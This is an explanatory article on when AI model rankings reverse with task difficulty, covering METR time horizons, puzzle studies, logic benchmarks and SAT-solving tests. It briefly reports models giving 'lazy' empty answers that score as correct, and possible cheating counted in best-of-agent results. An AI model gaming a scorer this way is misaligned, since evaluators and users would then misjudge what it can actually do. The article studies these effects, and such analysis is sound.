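Two newer models give a clearer example. METR estimated 50% horizons of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5 hours 50 minutes for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their 80% horizons were 1 hour 10 minutes and 1 hour 30 minutes, respectively. The models' success curves therefore have slopes of about 0.60 and 1.02 and cross at a task length of about 2 hours 8 minutes, where both models succeed 74% of the time.

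| Task length | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 87% | 92% |
| 2 hours 8 minutes | 74% | 74% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 42% |

Both sets of estimates come from the enlarged set of tasks and the corrected procedure. If the fitted curves are right, Gemini 3.1 Pro is the better choice for half-hour jobs and Opus 4.6 for day-long ones. But METR found several reasons to distrust differences in the curves' slopes.

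### The case for one slope

METR tested whether giving each model its own slope improves predictions of results not used in the fit. For each model, it left out one family of tasks, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the model's results on the missing family. It repeated this for every family and compared about a dozen kinds of curve. A logistic curve with one slope for all models predicted best on both of METR's measures.

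METR also tried fitting a separate slope for each model while pulling the slopes towards their average. If the slopes truly differed and the differences were detectable in the data, a moderate pull should predict best. Instead, predictions kept improving as METR increased the pull, up to the limit where all models share a single slope.

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, reached a similar result with 26 AI models. A common slope predicted better than separate slopes on 11 of the 12 ways they scored predictions. With a common slope, the models' curves cannot cross, and the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model.

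These tests show that, with about 230 tasks, the error in estimating each model's slope outweighs whatever the separate slopes add. They do not prove that all slopes are equal. They average over all the models, so they could miss a difference between two of them.

### Failures on very short tasks

The logistic curve is very close to 100% on short tasks, so a failure there has an outsized effect on the fit. The fitting penalty for each result is minus the logarithm of the probability the curve gave it. The penalty for a failure is 0.69 when the curve predicts 50% success but 6.9 when it predicts 99.9%. A few careless failures on trivial tasks can therefore flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon.

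As a demonstration, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every attempt on tasks under 15 minutes. This could only improve the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. These horizons imply that its slope rose from 0.60 to at least 0.9, which is more than the difference in slope between Opus 4.5 and Codex-Max in the original estimates.

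With the changed results, Opus 4.6 would also have had longer horizons than Gemini 3.1 Pro at both success rates. The comparison is unfair to Gemini because METR did not remove Gemini's own short-task failures. But it shows that failures on tasks of a few minutes can determine which model appears better at tasks of an hour or more.

The failures are real, and a user with many trivial tasks should care about them. They may even amount to a reversal between trivial tasks and long ones, but they are little evidence of the task length at which the models' ranking reverses. To find that length, we would need to compare results on tasks close to the supposed crossing. METR also tried curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks, for instance by capping success at 99.5%.

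### Noise in the task lengths

People differ greatly in how long they take on the same task. METR estimated that 80% of single timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. Averaging four timings would narrow the factor for timings from about three to about 1.65.

Such errors flatten the success curves. Tasks labelled four hours include some that take one hour and some that take ten, so the success rate at four hours mixes easier and harder tasks. The longest labels are also the most likely to be overestimates, which inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models.

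METR estimated the effect of noise in the task lengths by adding more noise, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised its 80% horizon from 70 to 76 minutes. The implied slope rose from 0.60 to 0.77. The adjustment is very uncertain, because the same amount of added noise sometimes left the 50% horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

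Noise in the task-length labels could make two models' fitted curves cross even if the models truly had the same slope, because it distorts the logistic shape by different amounts for models at different points on the scale. It could not make their underlying success rates cross, since each task's true length is the same for both models. METR found that noise had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so it may have inflated Opus 4.5's lead over Codex-Max on long tasks.

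METR's task lengths also exclude failed human attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included those attempts and found that horizons rose by 28% to 47%, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The growth of AI capability is thus much better established than any one model's horizon, and a reversal depends on the horizons.

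Even perfect timings would not make task length a uniform scale of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve shared by all models. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for AI models than a two-minute one. The original 80% horizons of Opus 4.5 and Codex-Max were close to the upper end of this range, so the five minutes between them may represent almost no difference in difficulty.

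### Why slopes might really differ

There are still good reasons to expect longer tasks to affect models differently. If an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of human work that a task represents, its chance of success is 2^(−t/h), where t is the time the task takes a human and h is the agent's 50% horizon. Its 80% horizon is then about 32% of its 50% horizon. The ratio is 26% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is fairly close, but only 10% for Opus 4.6. We would expect a ratio this low if success depends more on whether the model has the right skill for a task than on how long it has to avoid mistakes.

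Success also fell more slowly with task length for METR's human testers than for GPT-5. GPT-5 was more reliable than the testers on tasks of up to about four and a half hours, and less reliable on longer ones. METR has doubts about how hard the testers tried, so this is weak evidence about human ability, but it suggests that the effect of length on success can differ between test-takers.

A flat curve can also reflect the kinds of task at each length. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that success on a few long tasks can greatly extend a model's horizon. It suggests that Opus 4.5 did poorly on tasks of 2 to 4 hours because many concerned cybersecurity, which Anthropic may have avoided in training. By one reading of METR's charts, the model passed about a quarter of the attempts on those tasks and about half on tasks of 4 to 16 hours, a rise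 that cannot be fitted by a curve that only falls as tasks get longer.

The same problem affects Opus 4.6. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 10%, but Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. The drop came almost entirely from leaving out RE-Bench, whose five tasks are all public. In these tasks an agent has to optimise something, such as the speed of a program, and Opus 4.6 seems particularly good at that.

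Opus 4.6's flat curve may therefore reflect strength at optimisation rather than an advantage on long tasks in general, so a user with long tasks of another kind could not rely on the crossing. Formulas with many quantifier blocks posed a similar problem, because so many of them came from games.

To separate the effect of length from that of type, evaluators would need tasks of the same type at many lengths, such as optimisation problems that take a person ten minutes, one hour and ten hours. If Opus 4.6 gained on Gemini 3.1 Pro as tasks of each type got longer, the difference in slope would reflect length rather than type. Evaluators should also time people on the long tasks, because most of those lengths are currently expert estimates.

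An easier test would use METR's existing results. An analyst could draw task families at random many times, fit both models' curves to each draw, and count how often the curves cross within the range of task lengths. Raw success rates on each side of the crossing would show whether each model leads where its curve is higher. A new set of tasks would provide a further check. The enlarged set was only a partial check for Opus 4.5 and Codex-Max, because 155 of its 228 tasks came from the old set, many of them unchanged.

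### Models that outrun the tasks

By early 2026 the best models were passing most of METR's tasks, which made their horizons hard to measure. No task was longer than 30 hours, so the results hardly constrained the right-hand side of a strong model's curve, and the 50% horizon depended increasingly on the curve's assumed shape. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon, and the upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task.

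METR had checked for such a ceiling in its report on Codex-Max. It combined the best result from any real agent on each task into one imaginary agent, much like the virtual best solver. This agent had a 50% horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for Codex-Max. Different agents may therefore have succeeded on different tasks, although METR warned that taking the best result on each task also favors lucky successes and may count some cheating.

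In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The model's 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, well within the range of the tasks. METR can therefore measure the 80% horizon of very strong models more reliably than the 50% horizon, but detecting a ranking reversal between the two success rates requires both measurements.

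*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's tests in November 2026. The update added tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI capability kept growing exponentially on some measures, but the models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

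Strong models' scores can differ more on longer tasks, but these tasks may also make the effect of length harder to interpret. If the longest tasks in a collection are also the most open-ended, the success rate of a model with weak judgement will fall more steeply as tasks get longer, even if the model has no trouble with length itself. Evaluators would have to sort such tasks by both length and open-endedness to separate the two effects.

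METR has also used a measure that does not depend on task length. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes METR's November assessment of Anthropic, in which METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate drew on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks into one score. The index can rank models that are too capable for any one set of tasks to measure, but it cannot show a reversal because it gives each model a single ability score.

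## Reversals on puzzles and question benchmarks

Evaluators can vary a puzzle's difficulty without changing its rules, because adding a disk or a block only makes the puzzle longer. In 2025, researchers at Apple used puzzles to compare language models with and without extended reasoning and reported that the ranking depended on the puzzle's size.

### Four puzzles of adjustable size

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used these four puzzles:

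| Puzzle | Task | Size n | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | Disks | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap the red and blue checkers in a row with one empty space | Checkers of each colour | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents across, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | Actor-agent pairs | 11 for n = 3 |
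| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a target stack | Blocks | Roughly proportional to n |

The study compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3, a standard model with the same base. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole attempt a failure.

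On small puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles the reasoning models did better, and on large ones every model scored close to zero. For Tower of Hanoi, Shojaee and colleagues count up to four disks as simple, five to seven as moderate and eight or more as complex. They show accuracy only in charts, so the exact size at which the reasoning models moved ahead is uncertain.

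The reasoning models failed at very different solution lengths depending on the puzzle. They began to collapse at seven or eight disks in Tower of Hanoi, which take 127 or 255 moves, but at only 24 moves in Checker Jumping and 11 in River Crossing. The number of moves therefore measures hardness within a puzzle but not across puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models may have seen few large River Crossing puzzles in training.

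Near the point of collapse, the models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles grew, although they were mostly far below the token limit. The drop was largest for OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller for Claude.

### The dispute over the collapse

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. The Apple researchers had counted these cases as failures. Lawsen also argued that models sometimes cut a long list of moves short on purpose. A 15-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 32,767 moves, or about 330,000 tokens at Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the moves, several models usually got it right in under 5,000 tokens, in a small number of trials.

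The token limit cannot explain the failures at eight disks, where the full list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. In a revision of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable River Crossing cases and Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They noted that models mostly failed River Crossing starting at three pairs, a solvable size, and that the first illegal move with eight disks typically came around move 40. Giving the models the algorithm in the prompt hardly helped.

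The collapse is sharp partly because larger puzzles take more moves, and each move is another chance to make a mistake. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time, the eight-disk puzzle 8% and the nine-disk puzzle less than 1%. But a constant error rate does not fit the results. Claude solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. With an error rate high enough to cause a first mistake around move 40, it would have failed about half of those attempts, so the error rate per move must rise as the puzzle grows.

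Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, which removed the problem of long answers, but the model still began to fail at about eight disks. In River Crossing, it reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs when the boat held four people. The hardest cases had four or five pairs and a three-person boat, so the number of pairs is a poor measure of hardness unless the boat size is fixed.

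*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a larger test, also found a sharp drop on Tower of Hanoi. Most open-weight models did well with three to five disks and failed completely with six or more. All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so the puzzle sizes at which those models failed are a poor guide to where models of late 2026 fail.

### How real is the standard models' lead?

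A ranking reversal requires the standard models to be truly better on small puzzles, and the evidence for this is weak. If a standard model solved a small puzzle on all 25 attempts, the reasoning model would have to fail at least six times for Fisher's exact test to give a p-value below 5%. Each size also has essentially one puzzle, so the 25 attempts measure a model's reliability on that puzzle, not on others of similar difficulty.

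In part of the analysis, Shojaee and colleagues gave both models the same total token budget and counted a success if any attempt within it was correct. A standard model writes shorter answers, so it gets more attempts. This comparison is fair for someone who pays by the token and can check the answers, but it mixes token efficiency with ability. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only one reasoning model, so their results do not help settle this.

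Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison in *OptimalThinkingBench*, running some models both with and without reasoning on 1,460 easy questions and 610 hard ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Easy, standard | Easy, reasoning | Hard, standard | Hard, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.0 | 93.8 | 6.9 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9 | 98.1 | 14.0 | 47.7 |
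| Qwen3-235B | 96.9 | 98.3 | 18.9 | 55.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4 | 99.3 | 32.1 | 58.3 |

Reasoning helped all four models on both sets. The size of the gap on hard questions means little, because Aggarwal and colleagues kept only tasks on which Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning beat Qwen3-235B without it by more than ten points. That selection does not affect the easy questions, which show no sign of a reversal in accuracy.

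However, the ranking reverses when token use is counted. With reasoning on, the four models used about 700 to 1,600 tokens on questions such as how many centimetres there are in a one-metre rod. Aggarwal and colleagues also computed a score that counts a correct answer only if the model stays within a token limit, averaged over limits up to 1,000. Qwen3-8B scores 95.8 on this measure without reasoning and 16.3 with it. The ranking on easy questions therefore depends on the token limit, just as a solver's ranking can depend on the time limit.

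Standard models are sometimes more accurate than reasoning models. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds on questions about what other people believe or want. The standard models beat their reasoning counterparts in every pairing on the ToMATO benchmark but lost every pairing on ToMBench. A third benchmark, HiToM, has a structural parameter, the number of nested beliefs ("Ann thinks that Ben thinks that…"). At the highest level of nesting, Qwen3-32B solved 49 questions only with reasoning and 39 only without it, a difference chance could easily produce.

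The limit of 2,048 tokens per answer may have lowered the reasoning models' scores in this study. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM were mostly 8,000 to 10,000 characters long, which is roughly where the limit would cut them off. When Gong and colleagues made Qwen3-8B stop reasoning after 1,500 tokens and answer, its score rose from 48% to 71%, above the 56% it scored without reasoning.

### Logic problems with adjustable depth and width

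*QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a logic benchmark whose difficulty can be adjusted in several ways. Each problem gives a list of rules, such as "every student who has passed the exam and taken the course can graduate", and the model being tested must decide whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown. Depth is the number of rules in the basic chain, and width is the number of extra conditions and alternatives attached to them. Both range from 5 to 20. A program builds each problem in formal logic, a language model puts it into English, and a theorem prover checks that the translation has not changed the answer.

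The benchmark has 2,880 problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99.0% of them and GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort solved 97.4%, and each model's accuracy stayed about the same as depth and width increased. Qwen3.5-27B scored 9 points lower on the most complex combination of depth and width than on the simplest, and DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning scored 13 points lower. Weaker models varied more. The two leaders scored so close to 100% that the benchmark could hardly have revealed a reversal between them, and longer chains would be needed to separate them.

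Zheng and colleagues also added up to 20 irrelevant rules, called distractors. Among the eight models, three of the 28 pairs change order between 0 and 20 distractors. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 576 problems at each level.

| Pair | No distractors | 20 distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B / DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 97.2 / 92.4 | 87.8 / 89.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning / Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7 / 85.9 | 66.2 / 76.6 |
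| Qwen3-32B / GPT-5.4 without reasoning | 76.7 / 68.1 | 50.3 / 54.7 |

In each pair, only one of the two leads is larger than chance would explain, at least without a paired test. But in every pair, the gap changes with the number of distractors by about three standard errors or more. As with the QBF solvers Rev-Qfun and Heretic, this is good evidence of an interaction but not of a reversal. Being a reasoning model does not explain the direction of the change. As distractors increased, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a reasoning model, overtook a standard model, while Qwen3-32B, also a reasoning model, fell behind one.

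Sorting the same problems by their correct answer gives a much clearer reversal. GPT-5.4 without reasoning was right on 92.0% of the problems whose answer was "unknown", compared with 74.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On problems whose answer was "false", it was right on only 11.9%, compared with 67.5% for Claude, and it answered "unknown" on nearly all the rest. Like the models that always answered "yes" or "no" on Web of Lies, it gives one answer too often, so its rank depends more on the proportion of "unknown" problems than on problem depth.

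### Giving hard questions more weight

Most benchmarks have no dial for difficulty, so evaluators have to infer it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, present a method, first called RankLLM, that estimates the difficulty of questions and the competence of models together. It adapts the idea behind PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, in which a link from an important page counts for more. Here a model earns more from solving a hard question, and a question becomes harder when a strong model fails it:

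- A model's score is the sum, over the questions it solved, of each question's difficulty divided by the number of models that solved it.
- A question's difficulty is the sum, over the models that failed it, of each model's score divided by the number of questions that model failed.

A computer starts with equal values and applies the two rules in turn until the numbers settle, which took nine rounds. The method also gives every model and question a small fixed share, which guarantees that the numbers settle. Rare successes count for a great deal because each question's difficulty is split equally among the models that solved it. A model gets half the difficulty of a question that only two models solved, but a twenty-fifth if 25 models solved it.

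Zhang and colleagues applied the method to 30 models, most of them from 2024, and 35,550 questions from six benchmarks. Of the 30 models, 24 had a different rank than under plain accuracy. The average shift was 1.6 places and the largest was four. The rank correlation between the two lists is 0.85 in one part of the paper and 0.88 in another, so roughly 27 to 33 of the 435 pairs of models (6% to 8%) changed order.

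A few lucky answers may change the order of models with similar scores. In a simulated test, Zhang and colleagues gave two invented models 85 right answers each out of 100. The first solved five hard and ten medium questions, and the second solved four hard and eleven medium ones. EIP scored the first 100 and the second 95.5. Zhang and colleagues count this as a success because they had defined the first model as better, but with real models a difference of one question would be no evidence that one is better.

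The shifts were largest at the bottom of the list, averaging 2.4 places for the ten least accurate models and 1.0 for the ten most accurate. Qwen2-0.5B, with an accuracy of 20.2%, ranked above a DeepSeek model with 30.5% because it solved 5.5% of the hard questions, compared with 2.4% for the DeepSeek model. Guessing may account for this, since almost two thirds of the questions are multiple choice. On questions where most models choose the same plausible wrong answer, a model that guesses at random can do better than a more capable model that tends to choose that answer.

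### A leaderboard with three tiers

BeyondBench, a benchmark by Srivastava and colleagues, reports scores in three tiers. The easy tier has 29 tasks, such as arithmetic and counting, the medium tier has number sequences, and the hard tier has ten kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku and Tower of Hanoi. A program generates new problems for every test, so models cannot have memorised the answers.

Its table lists 15 closed models from OpenAI and Google, which make 105 pairs. In 11 pairs (10%), one model leads on the easy tier and the other on the hard tier. Few of these would convince a sceptic:

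- In three pairs, such as GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, the models are too close on the easy tier for the order to mean anything.
- In two pairs, o3 leads GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano on easy problems and trails them on hard ones, but the GPT-5 results include runs with tools such as code execution. Without tools, GPT-5-nano's overall accuracy falls by 44 points.
- In four pairs, GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1-mini leads Gemini 2.5 Pro or Flash on easy problems and trails on hard ones. The Gemini models ignored the required answer format on 13% and 4% of easy problems respectively, more than enough to account for their deficits.
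- In the last two pairs, GPT-4o leads Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 2.0 Flash on easy problems and trails them on hard ones. Formatting cannot explain these.

The two GPT-4o cases look real, although GPT-4o's lead over Flash-Lite on easy problems is only 1.9 points. That is about two standard errors if each model attempted 100 problems per task.

The open-weight models include a clearer case that resembles the Apple result. Microsoft's Phi-4 and its reasoning version both have 14 billion parameters. On the easy tier, Phi-4 scored 78.9% and the reasoning version 72.2%, although both followed the answer format about equally well. On the hard tier, the reasoning version scored higher, at 36.2% to Phi-4's 28.2%. Judging by the spread over three runs, each gap is more than three standard errors.

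The pattern does not hold for other pairs from the same families. The smaller Phi-4-mini did better with reasoning on all three tiers. A second reasoning version of Phi-4 scored lower than the standard model on the easy tier, higher on the medium tier and the same on the hard tier. The standard version of Qwen3-30B scored higher than the reasoning version on the easy and hard tiers, but lower on the medium tier.

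Each tier has its own tasks, so we cannot separate the effect of difficulty from that of task type in these results. Even within a task, larger problems are not always harder. On puzzles in which letters stand for digits, the accuracy of GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, rose from 78% to 90% as the words grew longer, perhaps because longer words give more clues.

### How common reversals are

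Solver rankings reverse far more often. Among the five QBF solvers that won at least one of Lonsing and Egly's groups, nine of the ten pairs change order between formulas with up to three quantifier blocks and those with more. In three of these reversals, all involving GhostQ, the gap between the solvers is larger than chance would explain in both sets of formulas. Including only group winners makes reversals more likely, but 90% is still far above the 10% of pairs that reverse on BeyondBench and the 11% on Zheng and colleagues' benchmark.

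Well-supported reversals by difficulty are rare between AI models of similar design. On BeyondBench, 5 of the 61 pairs of closed models from the same developer (8%) change order, and each of these reversals is either too close to call or complicated by tool use. Among pairs from different developers, 6 of 44 (14%) change order, including the two GPT-4o cases. The developer is only a rough guide to design, and with so few pairs, many of them overlapping, the difference could be chance.

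Adding extended reasoning is the closest these tests come to changing the method, and it sometimes reverses the ranking. The Phi-4 pair is the best example, but the four models that Aggarwal and colleagues ran with and without extended reasoning show no reversal in accuracy. More often, the reasoning model ties or leads on easy questions and has a larger lead on hard ones, while using many more tokens.

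Language models probably differ from solvers here because they learn from similar text with similar methods, so the same questions tend to be hard for all of them. Expansion and clause learning differ much more in which formulas are hard for them. The largest reversals between language models have come from grouping questions by task type or by correct answer, as with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. This suggests that evaluators looking for reversals should try those groupings before difficulty.

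## How language models and solvers differ on the same formulas

Researchers have also tested language models on the kinds of formula they use to test solvers. The instances have the same structural parameters, so any difference in results comes from the models and solvers themselves or from how researchers score them.

### Two studies of random 3-SAT

Solvers find random 3-SAT hardest near 4.26 clauses per variable. Two studies asked whether language models do too, and they reached opposite answers.

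Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, tested five models on about 5,000 formulas with at most 10 variables and between 1 and 11 clauses per variable. Their main experiment turned each formula into a menu puzzle, in which each clause became a person who likes some dishes and dislikes others. The model had to choose dishes so that everyone got at least one wish, or return empty lists if no choice worked. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 did best on formulas with few or many clauses per variable, and their accuracy fell to about 10% in the region where solvers slow down. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 also struggled in that region, but its accuracy there was still higher than that of the other four on easy formulas.

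*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, by Zhang, Chen and Chen, tested 12 models. The first experiment asked them to classify formulas with 75 variables as satisfiable or unsatisfiable, using 320 formulas at each of five ratios from 3.5 to 5.5. Most models answered "satisfiable" almost every time, so their accuracy was close to 100% at the lowest ratio and close to zero at 5.0 and above, with no dip in the middle. GPT-5 and o1 were the main exceptions. GPT-5 answered "satisfiable" less often as the ratio rose, but this decline was later and more gradual than the decline in the share of formulas that were satisfiable.

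The models also had to report how many guesses and backtracks they had made. The reported numbers had no consistent peak near 4.26, but this is weak evidence about how the models worked, since a model can report a number without having counted anything.

A second experiment used only unsatisfiable formulas, with 5 to 140 variables and ratios between 3.5 and 4.0. Accuracy fell as the number of variables grew, with sharp drops from 25 variables on. Reasoning models did better than the others, but their accuracy also fell.

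### Why the results differ

A formula with 10 variables has 1,024 assignments, and a model can work through a good part of them in its written reasoning. With 75 variables, there are about 4 × 10²² assignments. If a model is only guessing at every ratio of clauses to variables, its accuracy should not dip at the ratios where the search is harder.

The tasks also differed. In the menu puzzle, a model gets no credit for guessing that a solution exists unless it finds one. When the answer is only "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", a model that always answers "satisfiable" has an accuracy equal to the share of satisfiable formulas. That share fell from almost 100% to almost zero over the range that Zhang, Chen and Chen tested, so the accuracy of most models followed the mix of formulas rather than their difficulty. But the difference in tasks cannot be the whole explanation, because Hazra and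 colleagues found a similar dip in a yes-or-no version of their puzzle.

Even a dip like theirs does not prove that a model is searching. A program could try 20 random assignments on a formula with 10 variables and answer "unsatisfiable" if none works. On average, a random assignment satisfies all m clauses with probability (7/8)ᵐ.

| Clauses | Chance that one random assignment works | What happens |
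|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | The program almost always finds a solution |
| 43 | 0.3% | It finds one for at most 6% of formulas |
| 80 | 0.002% | At least 97% of formulas are unsatisfiable, so giving up is usually right |

The program's accuracy is high, then low, then high again, although it hardly searches. Some models behaved a little like this. Hazra and colleagues describe "lazy" replies in which a model outlined a method, wrote that carrying it out was impractical, and returned an empty answer, which counts as correct when the formula is unsatisfiable. Most of the models also did better on formulas with a larger share of satisfying assignments, as random trials would.

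DeepSeek-R1 seems more likely to be really searching. Its accuracy hardly depended on the share of assignments that satisfy the formula, and in its written reasoning it made guesses, worked out their consequences and backtracked.

The rise in accuracy at high ratios also depends on how readily a model answers "unsatisfiable". A year earlier, *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2024) had reported this rise only in GPT-4. The other models it tested, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, still did badly on formulas with many clauses.

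Sorting formulas by clause-to-variable ratio is therefore risky when comparing language models. As on Web of Lies, two models that each favour one answer could appear to switch rank order only because the mix of correct answers changes as the ratio changes. Evaluators can avoid this by scoring satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas separately at each ratio.

### Scoring formulas in pairs

Zhang, Chen and Chen dealt with the changing mix of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas by testing models on pairs, one of each kind. They took an unsatisfiable formula and changed one literal or deleted one clause to make it satisfiable, checking the result with a solver. They made 70 pairs for each number of variables. A model earns credit for a pair only if it is right about both formulas, and the share of pairs it gets right is its accurate differentiation rate. A model that always answers "satisfiable"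 has 50% accuracy on the pairs but an accurate differentiation rate of zero.

Let s be the share of satisfiable formulas a model gets right and u the share of unsatisfiable ones. Its accuracy is (s + u)/2, and its paired score P lies in the range

s + u − 1 ≤ P ≤ the smaller of s and u.

The two scores can therefore rank models differently. Suppose model A gets every satisfiable formula right and 60% of the unsatisfiable ones. Its accuracy is 80% and its paired score is 60%. If model B gets both formulas right in 75% of pairs and both wrong in the rest, it scores 75% on each measure, which puts it behind A on accuracy but ahead on pairs.

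In the actual results, GPT-5 led on both accuracy and paired score. A paired score can never exceed accuracy, so GPT-5's paired score of 79% at 25 variables means its accuracy was at least 79%. The other models had accuracies near 50%, so their paired scores could not be higher than GPT-5's. Among those models, the paired score mostly separated ones that were almost tied on accuracy, with reasoning models above the rest.

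Some of that separation may be unrelated to ability. A model that answers "satisfiable" at random with probability q gets both formulas right with probability q(1 − q), which is 25% if q is 50% and 9% if q is 90%. Two such models would both have 50% accuracy, but the paired score would rank the first well above the second. At 25 variables many models had paired scores below 20%, so their order may only reflect how strongly each favoured a single answer.

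Every such guesser has an accuracy of 50% on the pairs, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from the balanced pairs rather than from the new score. GPT-5's results on a set of graph-colouring problems also suggest this. It was right on about 76% of one kind of formula and 78% of the other. Its paired score was 60%, close to the 59% (0.76 × 0.78) expected if success on one member of a pair were unrelated to success on the other.

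### Wrong answers and time-outs

Language models often give a wrong answer where a solver would give none. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) reports that Llama3-70B called 80% of unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable at the difficulty levels the paper labels "frontier". Prompts worded to pressure the model raised the rate.

A model can also correctly call a formula satisfiable without finding an assignment that satisfies it. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 2-SAT, in which every clause has at most two literals and a simple algorithm finds the answer quickly. On one family of satisfiable formulas with 200 clauses, Llama-3.3-70B answered "satisfiable" 98% of the time, but none of its assignments were valid. GPT-OSS-120B gave the right verdict only 73% of the time, but 23% of its assignments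 were valid. The ranking of these two models therefore reverses when they are scored on assignments instead of verdicts.

Reasoning models, like solvers, sometimes run out of time. GPT-5 finished only about 20% of its runs on pairs with 50 variables, and Zhang, Chen and Chen report a paired score of 35% for it there. This score must leave out the unfinished runs, because it is higher than the share of runs that finished. If unfinished runs counted as failures, as they would for a solver, the score would be roughly 7%.

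Verma (2026) counted missing verdicts as wrong in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*. Mistral Large 3 scored 38% on satisfiable random formulas because it gave no verdict on 58% of them. It was right on about nine in ten of those it answered.

One number is enough to rank solvers because they fail in only one way. Evaluators need to report a language model's wrong and missing answers separately, because a user who can try another method may much prefer no answer to a wrong one.

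### Solver effort and model errors

A formula is hard for a solver if it takes a long time to solve, and hard for a language model if the model often gets it wrong. Verma tested whether the same formulas are hard for both by comparing formulas that have nearly the same clause-to-variable ratio but take a solver very different amounts of work.

Each formula describes a graph in which every line is a variable. For each point, the clauses require the number of true lines meeting there to be either odd or even. Each true line is counted at both of its ends, so the counts for all points always add up to an even number. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable if an odd number of points must have odd counts. Such formulas are hard for clause-learning solvers when the graph is an expander, in which every part has many links to the rest, and much easier when it is a ladder, with two rails joined by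 rungs.

The table shows the median number of dead ends that the solver Glucose reached on formulas with about 24 variables, and the percentage of correct verdicts from three language models on formulas with 12 to 30 variables. Each percentage comes from 60 formulas.

| Formulas | Dead ends for Glucose | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expander, unsatisfiable | 113 | 18 | 53 | 30 |
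| Ladder, unsatisfiable | 33 | 38 | 22 | 47 |
| Random, unsatisfiable | 11 | 27 | 0 | 2 |
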